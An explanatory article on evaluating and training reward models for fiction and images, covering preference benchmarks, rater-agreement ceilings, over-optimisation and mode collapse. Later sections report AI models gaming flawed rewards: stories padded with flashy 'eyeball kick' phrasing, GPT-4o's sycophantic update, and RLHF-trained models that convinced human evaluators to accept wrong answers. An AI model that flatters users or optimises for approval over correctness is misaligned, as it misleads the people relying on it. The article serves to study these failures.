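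A model can therefore score higher than the human agreement rate without having better taste than people. One rater predicts another imperfectly because both have quirks and make mistakes, while a model trained on many raters can learn what most of them prefer. The ceiling applies only to a model that makes the same prediction for everyone, so a personalised model could exceed it.

The ceiling also depends on how the developer turns votes into labels. If the label is the majority choice of three raters, 73% agreement gives a ceiling between 73% and 93%. Dropping pairs on which the raters disagreed raises the ceiling further. So two tests with the same stories and raters can produce quite different accuracies for the same reward model.

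### WritingPreferenceBench

General tests of reward models often pair a good response with one that is unsafe or factually wrong, so a model can score well by spotting errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which is designed to remove the errors and leave only differences in taste.

Two creative-writing instructors drafted short briefs for 51 kinds of writing, including poems, fantasy, product reviews and CVs. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the briefs into full requests, which the instructors checked. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each request. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

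Eleven annotators, four working in English and seven in Chinese, scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3. They had trained for eight hours, partly by discussing 50 practice examples. A score of 1 meant formulaic, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers accepted a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for other differences such as length. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

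The two-of-three rule is a weak filter, because if three annotators each prefer one of two responses, at least two of them must agree, even if they choose at random. The rule can exclude a pair only when at least one annotator scores the responses equally, so the minimum score gap probably excluded most of the rejected pairs.

The researchers tested three kinds of model. Sequence classifiers, the standard reward models, output a single number. Generative reward models write out their reasoning before they choose a response. Language-model judges are general chatbots given instructions but no special training.

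| Kind of model | Models tested | Mean accuracy over both languages | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifiers | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |
| Language-model judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |

The researchers contrast the 52.7% for sequence classifiers, an average of eight results, with 81.8% for generative models, the best single result. That result came from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the six generative results average about 65%. Another generative model of the same size scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese, below the best sequence classifier, RM-Mistral-7B, in both languages.

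The paper also describes the classifiers' results as statistically indistinguishable from chance. That can't be true of RM-Mistral-7B, which got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so this result is almost nine standard errors above chance.

There is probably a mistake in the results table too. Two classifiers from different developers, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Someone may have copied one model's row over the other's. Leaving out both rows raises the classifiers' average only to 54.7%, so the overall result changes little. The possible error matters more for the researchers' claim that larger classifiers do no better, because that claim relies on the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

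The paper also reports large differences between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, which the paper calls a catastrophic failure. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre seems to contain 11 pairs, and a score of 18.2% would mean 2 correct answers. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time. The table has 112 scores, covering seven reward models, eight genres and two languages, so chance alone should produce some extreme scores in the small genres. English scriptwriting and poetry appear to have only 23 and 25 pairs. The paper gives a minimum of 20 pairs per category in each language, but with 51 categories that would require at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and there are 600.

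Length is a more serious concern. The paper describes the responses as matched in length, yet the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long preferred responses account for part of the gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. For the Chinese responses, the averages are 1,874 and 1,458 words. Always picking the longer response might score higher than many of the models do, but the researchers don't report that baseline. A later benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), reuses 263 of the pairs and also describes them as matched in length, so anyone who uses either set should compare the lengths first.

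Some differences in correctness may also have remained. The annotators' guidelines covered grammar, logical structure and whether a response met the request's explicit constraints, so a response could score low because of a problem with any of these, not only because it lacked originality.

The researchers measured agreement at the end of the annotators' training but report no figure for it or for the finished pairs, so readers can't calculate the highest accuracy a model could consistently reach. The 81.8% result suggests that this limit is at least about that high in English, so disagreement probably doesn't fully explain the classifiers' low average. The average shows that most of these models were poor at predicting the preferences of four trained annotators in English and seven in Chinese, and other readers might have chosen differently.

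### LitBench

Reddit offers many more judges at no cost. On its forum r/WritingPrompts, people post ideas for stories, others reply with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these votes into pairwise comparisons.

A raw vote count is a poor measure of quality because a story gains votes by being posted early, and a difference of two or three votes could easily be luck. The researchers therefore filtered the data in four steps:

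1. They removed stories with fewer than 10 votes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. They paired stories written for the same prompt only if the vote counts differed by at least 25%.
3. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes was the later of the two. It had then won despite having less time to collect votes.
4. They balanced the lengths. The longer story had won 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until winners were as likely to be shorter as longer, across small and large differences in length.

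This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The stories in the test set averaged 550 words.

To see whether the filtering helped, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on larger, less filtered datasets. Accuracy levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs chosen without accounting for posting times. It levelled off at 70% with 1.03 million pairs chosen to account for posting times but not story length, and this model strongly preferred longer stories. The filtered set gave better results with far fewer pairs.

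However, the researchers had filtered the test pairs in the same way. A reward model that scores long stories higher must do badly on a test where long stories win only half the time. The experiment shows that training data should resemble the test data, but it can't show that the filtered votes are closer to what readers think of the stories.

The best reward model, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters, correctly predicted the preferred story in 78% of the test pairs. A generative model that answered just "A" or "B" did about as well. The best general chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, even though the researchers tried several prompts and averaged its results over both story orders. The chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the comparison shows that a small model trained on tens of thousands of this audience's choices can beat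 a much larger one.

Nobody can calculate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on these labels, because vote totals don't show how many people read both stories or how many of those readers preferred the one with fewer votes. A score of 78% could be close to that limit or far below it.

It is also unclear how much of the 78% comes from recognising good writing. Fein and colleagues looked for features that predicted the winners. Stories did better if they had inner reflection, witty dialogue or jokes about storytelling itself, and worse if they had long passages of world-building. A simple model based on such features predicted the winner in 61% of pairs. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they noticed that many winners had a twist or a clever punchline. They reasonably take the features as evidence that the votes capture aspects of writing quality, but the taste for twists and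 punchlines may also be particular to this forum, and a parent choosing a bedtime story about a bear might not share it.

The researchers then tested the reward model with new text and new readers. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and picked the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 of 46 crowd workers compared each pair, and they chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

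This is much lower than 78%, even though the reward model had picked the two extremes out of 64 stories, but the ceiling may also have been lower. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, two general readers picked the same passage only about 55% of the time. If the crowd workers agreed equally rarely, the ceiling would be between 55% and 66%, so 56.4% could be close to the best possible result or well below it. The result is more troubling for anyone who wants to use the reward model, because in either case these readers chose the story it scored highest only slightly more often than the one it scored lowest.

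An appendix reports five further tests, from earlier work on how to judge AI-written prose:

| Test | Pairs | Accuracy of the LitBench reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

The reward model was right on 52% of all 4,736 pairs. Fein and colleagues note that these tests mostly compare edited drafts of AI text, whereas LitBench compares whole stories by people. That difference helps explain the low scores, but they should still concern a developer, because in RLHF a reward model has to score the policy's own writing, which is much more like the AI drafts than like LitBench's Reddit stories.

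### StoryRMB

*StoryAlign*, by Haotian Xia and colleagues, introduces StoryRMB, a test with four stories per prompt instead of two. A reward model has to pick the chosen story over three rejected ones, so guessing gets 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, got 66.3% of the 1,133 sets right. The best existing model trained as a reward model got 49.7%, and the researchers' own StoryReward got 75.0%.

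These figures look lower than they would in a two-way test. Suppose a judge scores all four stories and rates the right one highest 66.3% of the time. Each time it fails, it rates between one and three of the rejected stories above the right one, so its average accuracy on individual pairs is between 66% and 89%. GPT-4o's score is therefore not comparable with a score of 66% on WritingPreferenceBench.

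Several reward models did worse than guessing, the lowest at 14.9%. A preference for AI text could explain this. In 509 of the sets, a person wrote the chosen story and AI models wrote the other three. In the remaining 624, AI models wrote all four. A reward model that never picked the human story and chose at random in the all-AI sets would score about 14%. The researchers did find that existing models were much less accurate when a person wrote the chosen story.

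How far this counts as a fault depends on the labels. The researchers presumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm it or mark the set "unsure", which gave them little opportunity to report that an AI story was better. The 91 unsure cases out of 600 were then dropped. College-educated general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues often preferred AI passages to human ones, so some readers might agree with the reward models' scores, though a trained writer probably would not.

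AI models also influenced the labels in the all-AI sets. Four language models scored the stories, and their rankings mostly agreed in 394 sets. For those sets, annotators only checked the combined ranking, and if an annotator couldn't decide, the AI ranking stood. People ranked the stories from scratch in the other 230 sets. In an appendix, an automated scoring method matched 94% of the labels in all-AI sets but only 54% in the sets with human stories. Part of that difference may come from AI judges agreeing with labels that other AI judges helped choose.

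A separate experiment provides better evidence for StoryReward. For each of about 100 prompts, annotators ranked 16 new AI stories, without AI votes, and several reward models each selected one as the best. The annotators ranked StoryReward's selection above another reward model's in 68% to 75% of cases, and below it in 14% to 26%. In the remaining cases, both models had selected the same story.

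Even StoryReward may use a shortcut. The stories it selects vary more in sentence length than the stories labelled best, and the researchers suspect that it learned to treat this variation, which is common in human writing, as a sign of quality. An earlier version, trained with human stories as the winners and AI stories as the losers, scored below 30% on StoryRMB, probably because it had learned to recognise superficial features of human prose.

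### Images

For images, agreement depends heavily on what raters are judging and which answers they can give. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared the same 400 pairs of generated images and either chose the image they preferred for the prompt or called a tie. When neither of two annotators called a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time, which would put the ceiling between 84% and 91%. When ties count as a third answer, their kappa is only 0.49. The 83.8% figure leaves out the close calls, so a reward model tested only on the remaining pairs would face an easier task than it does in use.

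Leaving out ties can even make a predictor look more accurate than any predictor of individual choices could be. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) tests the visual ideas of text-only language models. The researchers turned some of the ideas into images and asked three people to compare 160 pairs. All three agreed on 73.8% of the pairs, so two raters agreed roughly 82% of the time, and a predictor could match one rater's choices at most about 90% of the time. The researchers report that a ranking of the language models, based only on their text, matched people's choices in 96.6% of pairs. This figure could exceed 90% because they compared the ranking with majority verdicts and left out the pairs that the majority judged a tie. With those ties included, the figure was 89.9%.

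Agreement between models and people can be low. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), two models that predict image preferences, PickScore and ImageReward, had kappas of 0.16 and 0.13 with people's overall preferences, and GPT-4o had 0.18. If people pick each of two images equally often, a kappa of 0.16 means about 58% agreement. Whether that is poor or close to the best possible depends on how well people agreed with each other. GPT-4o matched people better on the objects in an image (0.23) than on its style (0.11), as one would expect if objects are easier to judge by a shared standard.

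HPSv3++, the successor to *HPSv3*, separates these questions. Annotators see six images and pick the best and worst twice, once for how well the images follow the prompt and once for how they look. A developer who keeps the answers separate can report an accuracy and a ceiling for each question. But the question about looks also covers distorted anatomy and visible artefacts, so a reward model could score high on it mostly by finding errors.

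### Whether reasoning helps

Results on WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench seem to conflict on whether a reward model should reason before it chooses. The most accurate model on WritingPreferenceBench does so, and the researchers conclude that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning. On LitBench, a generative reward model that answered immediately scored 78%, while one that explained its choice before answering scored 72%.

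LitBench has the better controlled comparison. Fein and colleagues trained both versions on the same story pairs, and the main difference was whether an explanation came before the answer. But they trained the reasoning version to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which picked the right story only 70% of the time on LitBench. The reward model may have learned this weaker judge's arguments and ended up about as accurate as that judge. The drop in accuracy also shrank as the models got larger, and larger reasoning models reached 74%. The experiment therefore shows that imitating these explanations reduced accuracy, but not that reasoning in general makes models worse at judging fiction.

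WritingPreferenceBench doesn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. All three generative reward models reasoned, but their training also differed from that of the classifiers. Their English scores ranged from 57% to 82%, so reasoning alone can't explain the highest score. The results for the 14 language-model judges are evidence against the researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps, since the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro got 68.7% without a reasoning mode. The researchers acknowledge these results and write that reasoning is no panacea.

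Differences in how the labels were produced might explain some of the conflict. Annotators for WritingPreferenceBench learned to apply written criteria, which a model can work through one at a time. Reddit readers may have voted for a story because it made them laugh, and explaining a joke is a poor way to tell whether it is funny. Reasoning could therefore help a model predict the trained annotators' labels but hurt when it predicts the votes. Nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without reasoning and comparing the two versions on both tests.

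How developers train the reasoning probably matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, explain that developers often train generative reward models with reinforcement learning, rewarding any verdict that matches the human label. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer on a hard mathematics problem, but when the model chooses between two stories, it leads to the correct verdict about half the time. Training then reinforces the bad reasoning along with the verdict.

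Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens. They broke people's explanations of their choices into separate points and had a language model count how many of those points appeared in a judge's reasons. In one example, people compared advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the right response. o3 gave three of the people's four points, including that the losing response broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini gave none of them, and praised the winning response for its emoji and for claiming in its heading to respect the limit.

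The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of people's reasons. Rewarding only correct verdicts made the match worse. On creative writing, it fell from 24% to 17%, although the verdicts improved. Among the reasons given for verdicts, the share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that in AI safety usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Their experiments don't show anything of that kind.

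Their remedy is to multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the model's reasons match people's. This raised the match on general data from 25% to 37% and improved accuracy on two tests that cover subjects such as code and mathematics. On creative writing, the new reward prevented the decline, but the match rose only from the original model's 24% to 25%.

The creative-writing data also show how much a published test can leave out. Three annotators judged each of 350 examples, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed. If "disagreed" means that the choice was not unanimous, two annotators agreed about 73% of the time on the full set. The ceiling would then be between 73% and 84% for the original examples, but much higher for the remaining 207.

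Matching people's reasons is also an imperfect goal because, as Wu's experiment suggested, people's explanations may not describe what caused their choices. A reward model could learn to give reasons people find respectable, such as a well-developed character, and still choose by length.

Other work also suggests that reasoning needs its own training. *UniCreative* (2026) describes a creative writing system whose judge reasons before comparing two texts, and reports that fine-tuning on preference data was crucial to stabilise that reasoning. Li and colleagues trained a second model on 12,000 human critiques to check what a reward model's critique covered and whether it was correct. On all seven of their tests, including LitBench, they report better results than from training on verdicts alone. Without good training, reasoning can lead a judge away from the question. *Alternating Reinforcement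 Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a reasoning judge comparing two answers about whether a thumb war is violent. The judge drifted into discussing war in general and ended without a decision.

The evidence fits the view that reasoning helps when training rewards a judge for finding relevant evidence, and can hurt when the judge only learns to produce plausible explanations. This is still a hypothesis for stories. A developer shouldn't choose a reasoning reward model because of the 81.8% result, or reject one because of LitBench.

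Developers can, however, check whether a model's stated reasons affect its verdicts. If a reward model prefers the plain bear story "because of its ending", they can replace only the ending with a weak one. If the model still prefers the story and still cites the ending, the stated reason probably had little effect on its choice.

### A test for the bear stories

Suppose the developer can collect 600 pairs for the test. The policy should write the stories in 400 of them, because the reward model will have to score the policy's stories. The other 200 should come from a second source, such as published children's stories or another company's model. If accuracy falls sharply on the second source, the reward model may have learned features of one kind of text, as the LitBench model seems to have done. The typical sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points for the 400 pairs and 3.5 for the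 200, so a small difference between the sources may be due to chance. Splitting the pairs into many genres would make the scores as unstable as those for Chinese poetry.

The two stories in each pair should be close in length, perhaps within 10%. If that rules out too many pairs, the developer can balance the lengths as Fein and colleagues did, so that people prefer the longer story in half of the pairs. The stories within a pair would still differ in length, so the developer should report accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the longer story and pairs in which they chose the shorter one. A reward model that scored 90% on the first group and 50% on the second would average 70% while relying heavily on length. Reporting the score of a rule that always picks the longer story also makes the problem easy to see.

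Four people who supplied none of the training data should judge each pair. If the same raters label both the training and test data, a reward model can score well by learning their particular habits. The new raters should resemble the product's users, which for bedtime stories means parents. The test should also use new prompts, so that its stories aren't too similar to those in the training data, such as stories about the same bear.

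The developer can then calculate the ceiling from the raters' answers, before removing any contested pairs. If the parents agree 65% of the time, the ceiling is between 65% and 77%, and the share of two-against-two splits helps narrow that range. Suppose the reward model scores 62%. It has achieved 80% of the possible improvement over guessing if the ceiling is 65%, but only 44% if the ceiling is 77%. With a 65% ceiling, a better reward model could gain at most 3 points, so the developer would learn more by finding out why the parents disagree.

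## Training on the reward, and how the faults show

A reward model that picks the better bear story 62% of the time can still be useful, but training exposes its errors more than a test does. The developer chooses the pairs in a test, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. A story can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the developer pushes for a high score, the more overrated stories the policy will write.

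### Picking the best of sixteen

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection: the policy writes n stories and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose scores and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected gain in quality is

quality gain = correlation × score gain = 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88

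The chosen story is better than average, but only half as much better as its score suggests.

If the rest of the score is random error, the chosen story was partly lucky. But suppose the rest comes from a shared liking for ornament:

score = 0.5 × quality + 0.87 × ornament

Here quality and ornament are unrelated, and all three quantities are in standard deviations. The reward's correlation with quality is still 0.5, so the highest-reward answer of 16 is again 0.88 better, but it is also 1.53 more ornate.

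Readers may not mind a little extra ornament but tire of a lot. Suppose that a story's craft rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation of score, and that the cost of extra ornament grows with the square of the increase:

| Rise in score | Gain in craft | Cost of extra ornament | Net change for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
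| 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.6 |

This is over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the stories have started to get worse. Picking the best of 16 stories stops close to the peak in quality. A developer would have to pick the best of about a thousand stories to raise the score by 3.2, and the best of about a million to raise it by 4.9. Reinforcement learning can raise the score that far without such a search, because it changes which stories the policy tends to write and then builds on the new ones.

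### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gave the standard measurements. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

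gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL of 7.4, when a typical answer has become about 1,600 times as probable as before. By a KL of 55, the gain is gone. Reinforcement learning raised and then lowered the gold score more slowly, relative to KL, than best-of-n selection did. Larger policies gained less but over-optimised by about the same amount.

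Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

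*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a later paper, adds the amount of preference data to the law. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, for best-of-n selection and for another way of optimising the policy. A developer could use such a law to estimate how much further training a larger dataset would support.

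These experiments probably understate the danger for stories. They count the gold model's score as true quality, so they can detect only the faults the proxy adds. If the gold model had learned from people who all overrate ornament, its score would rise as the stories became more ornate, and the curve would show an improvement.

### Effects that impress at a glance

One likely result of this pressure is the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase that catches the reader's attention at once. The blogger nostalgebraist borrowed the term from the poet Allen Ginsberg in "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", a post about fiction by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Scott Alexander discusses it in a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, with examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model trained to write fiction. In one, a woman finds her shadow under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke". In another,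 a jar of someone's laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floorboards.

Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, listed habits that several models share. The models reuse a small set of images, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats. They join something abstract to something physical, as in the jar of laughter. They also repeat themselves so much that a reader can recognise R1's style after about ten samples.

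Alexander argues that a model with limited ability, under strong pressure to please, learns "a few cheap tricks that work well on untrained readers". A phrase that joins an echo to granite sounds literary at first, which may be enough to win a quick comparison. He finds the same pattern in an account of Kenyan school essays, in which pupils memorised lists of "wow words" and never let a character simply walk. These pupils were also under pressure, writing for markers who, he thinks, had limited English themselves.

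Alexander infers the link to RLHF, saying only that both models were "likely" trained this way. DeepSeek has described R1's training in outline, but neither company has released the judgements behind its model's prose, so outsiders cannot check whether raters preferred the eyeball kicks. His point about limited ability is also doubtful for R1, which he calls small, because its 671 billion parameters made it one of the largest openly available models when it came out. The Kenyan comparison also allows another explanation, since a model could pick up formal, showy prose from its training text before any rater sees its work.

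A developer with access to the model could test this by counting such phrases in stories the model wrote before and after preference training, and in the stories that raters chose and rejected. If the phrases become common only after training, and the chosen stories contain more of them than the rejected ones, the raters are a likely cause.

Even careful raters could reward these tricks. A story with a serpent made of smoke may deserve to win its comparison, but the usual reward scores each story separately, so it doesn't penalize a model for putting the same serpent in every story.

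### A preference for the familiar

The loss of variety after training is called mode collapse. In an example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same pun each time, about a coffee that got mugged. They suggest that raters cause much of this through typicality bias, a preference for text that is familiar and easy to process. In their model,

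reward = usefulness + α × log(probability of the text under the starting model)

If α is above zero, raters favour the more predictable of two equally useful answers. When the developer also applies a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the best policy satisfies

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If the starting model ends the bear story in three equally good ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then setting α equal to β makes γ 2 and raises the probability of the most common ending to 66%. If γ is 5, it rises to 92%. This can happen even if no rater thinks that ending is better, because a slight preference for the familiar is enough to break the tie.

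To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of chatbot responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The estimated α was 0.57 with one starting model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating.

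This is good evidence that raters favoured typical responses, but weaker evidence of bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. HelpSteer also contains ratings of helpfulness, not of fiction. In a second test, on four datasets, untuned models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. But AI models had supplied some or all of the labels in two of those datasets.

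The estimates also don't show that the bias is strong enough to cause the collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* measures typicality as the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a 200-token response, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With a β of 0.1, that makes γ about 1.03, roughly the effect of lowering a chatbot's randomness setting from 1 to 0.97. The effect would be larger for a short joke or with a weaker penalty, but on these numbers typicality bias looks like one contributor among several.

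Other stages of training can also reduce variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, but the models produced the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the model's scores made the top option over a million times as probable as the alternatives. The researchers trace this to training models to follow instructions, which doesn't require preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety while imitating example answers and others during DPO. It also reports that collapse is not inevitable, and that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match.

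Some causes may lie outside the training method. A model can pick up clichés from its pretraining text, which now includes a lot of AI writing. Safety training might make it cautious about cruel or morally ambiguous characters. Developers may also have little commercial reason to improve fiction. Alexander guesses that OpenAI gave its fiction model few resources, because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned the model only once.

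### The same story in different words

Changing the wording doesn't necessarily make the stories themselves more varied. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared the plots, characters and narration of human and AI fiction. They took 10,272 short stories from published books and had an AI model infer a writing prompt from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from the same prompts. The full collection had 61,608 stories, averaging almost 5,000 words.

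An AI model compared a sample of the stories and proposed 304 features, such as how often the story jumps in time. A second model then recorded every feature for every story. In a check of 240 of its labels, it agreed closely with people, with an average kappa of 0.84.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
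| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Bodily sensations and metaphors convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

The AI version of a bear story would therefore probably run straight from the den to the beach and back, describe a tightening chest when the bear gets lost, and end with the bear reflecting on friendship. A program using only features like these, and none about style, scored 93.2% at telling human stories from AI stories, on a measure that balances both kinds of error. The five models also resembled one another. The program's six most common confusions were all between AI models, and even the two least similar models were closer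 to each other, on average, than any model was to the human authors.

The models' stories still differed in some ways. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, and Gemini set 88% of its stories somewhere bleak and oppressive. Events escalated least in Claude's stories.

Human stories were also more spread out, lying about a fifth further from their own average than each model's stories did from theirs. This compares thousands of authors with one model at a time, so it does not show that a model is more repetitive than a single novelist. Russell and colleagues also report that 24.7% of human stories were in the rarest tenth of the collection, compared with 7.1% of AI stories. Part of that gap comes from how they measured rarity. They used the distance to the 25 most similar stories, and because the collection has five AI stories for every human one, an AI story has far more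 close neighbours.

The prompts may also account for some of the similarity, since every model worked from the same summary. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) audits the method by examining which features relate to the prompt and how the automatic answers compare with a person's.

*StoryScope* describes finished models and does not test why they write this way. Some of the differences fit what raters seem to reward. General readers in the study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon praised passages that were easy to follow, and a single plot with a stated theme is easy to follow. But the human stories came from published anthologies, whose editors may favour complex plots. Isolating the effect of RLHF would require comparing stories by the same model before and after RLHF.

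### Images that score well

A glowing sunset might be the image equivalent of an eyeball kick. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, compares the sameness of chatbot prose to "the Midjourney look", the polished style of a popular image generator. The page treats both as side effects of learning from preferences.

Some researchers have trained generators directly on automatic scores. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Kevin Black and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on several such scores, including one from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which was trained on people's average ratings. The aesthetic score rose. Other rewards had unintended effects. When an AI judge scored how well pictures matched prompts about animals doing human activities, the pictures drifted towards a cartoon style. When the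 reward depended on showing the right number of animals, the generator sometimes drew something like the written number instead, and the judge wrongly scored the picture as correct.

People can easily spot the wrong number of animals in a picture, but they can't count the errors in an aesthetic score. If the predictor scores pictures with warm light higher, training on it will add warm light to a picture of a wet car park, and the score will rise even if the user wanted the car park to look dreary. A generator trained on average ratings may also stop producing the unconventional pictures that divide viewers.

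### Approval without improvement

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and people posted examples within days. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

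OpenAI changed several things at once, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. The case still shows why approval of individual answers can mislead. A user may give one flattering answer a thumbs-up but be annoyed or harmed by a chatbot that always flatters.

When a task has right and wrong answers, researchers can compare how often people approve a model's answers with how often those answers are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) made this comparison before and after RLHF, on questions and programming tasks. On questions, the share of answers that people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points with a general reward model and by 6.0 with one trained for that task. On programming, it rose by 14.3 points. The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. People accepted more of the wrong answers than before, often confidently.

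As a check, the researchers also trained models with a more accurate reward. These models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem lay mainly in the flawed reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

No one can run this comparison on bear stories, because there is no count of correct stories. If the share of readers who approve rises by ten points, the stories may have improved, or the policy may have learned to impress people who read quickly. The nearest substitute is to ask readers who have more time or more experience with the model. If people who read the new stories slowly, or who have used the chatbot for a month, like them less than first-time readers do, the policy has probably learned to make a good first impression.

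### Remedies during training

Stopping early works if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. In the gold-model experiments, the researchers could read the peak from a curve. With stories, the developer has to rely on readers' noisy comparisons with the starting model's stories. If 60% of 400 readers preferred stories from one saved copy of the policy to the starting model's, and 55% of another 400 preferred stories from a later copy, the drop would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

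A penalty for drifting from the starting model slows over-optimisation, but it may do little more than stopping training early would. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve its gold score. The typicality formula gives one reason to use the penalty anyway. If β is five times α, γ is only 1.2, so a strong penalty preserves more of the starting model's variety, along with its clichés.

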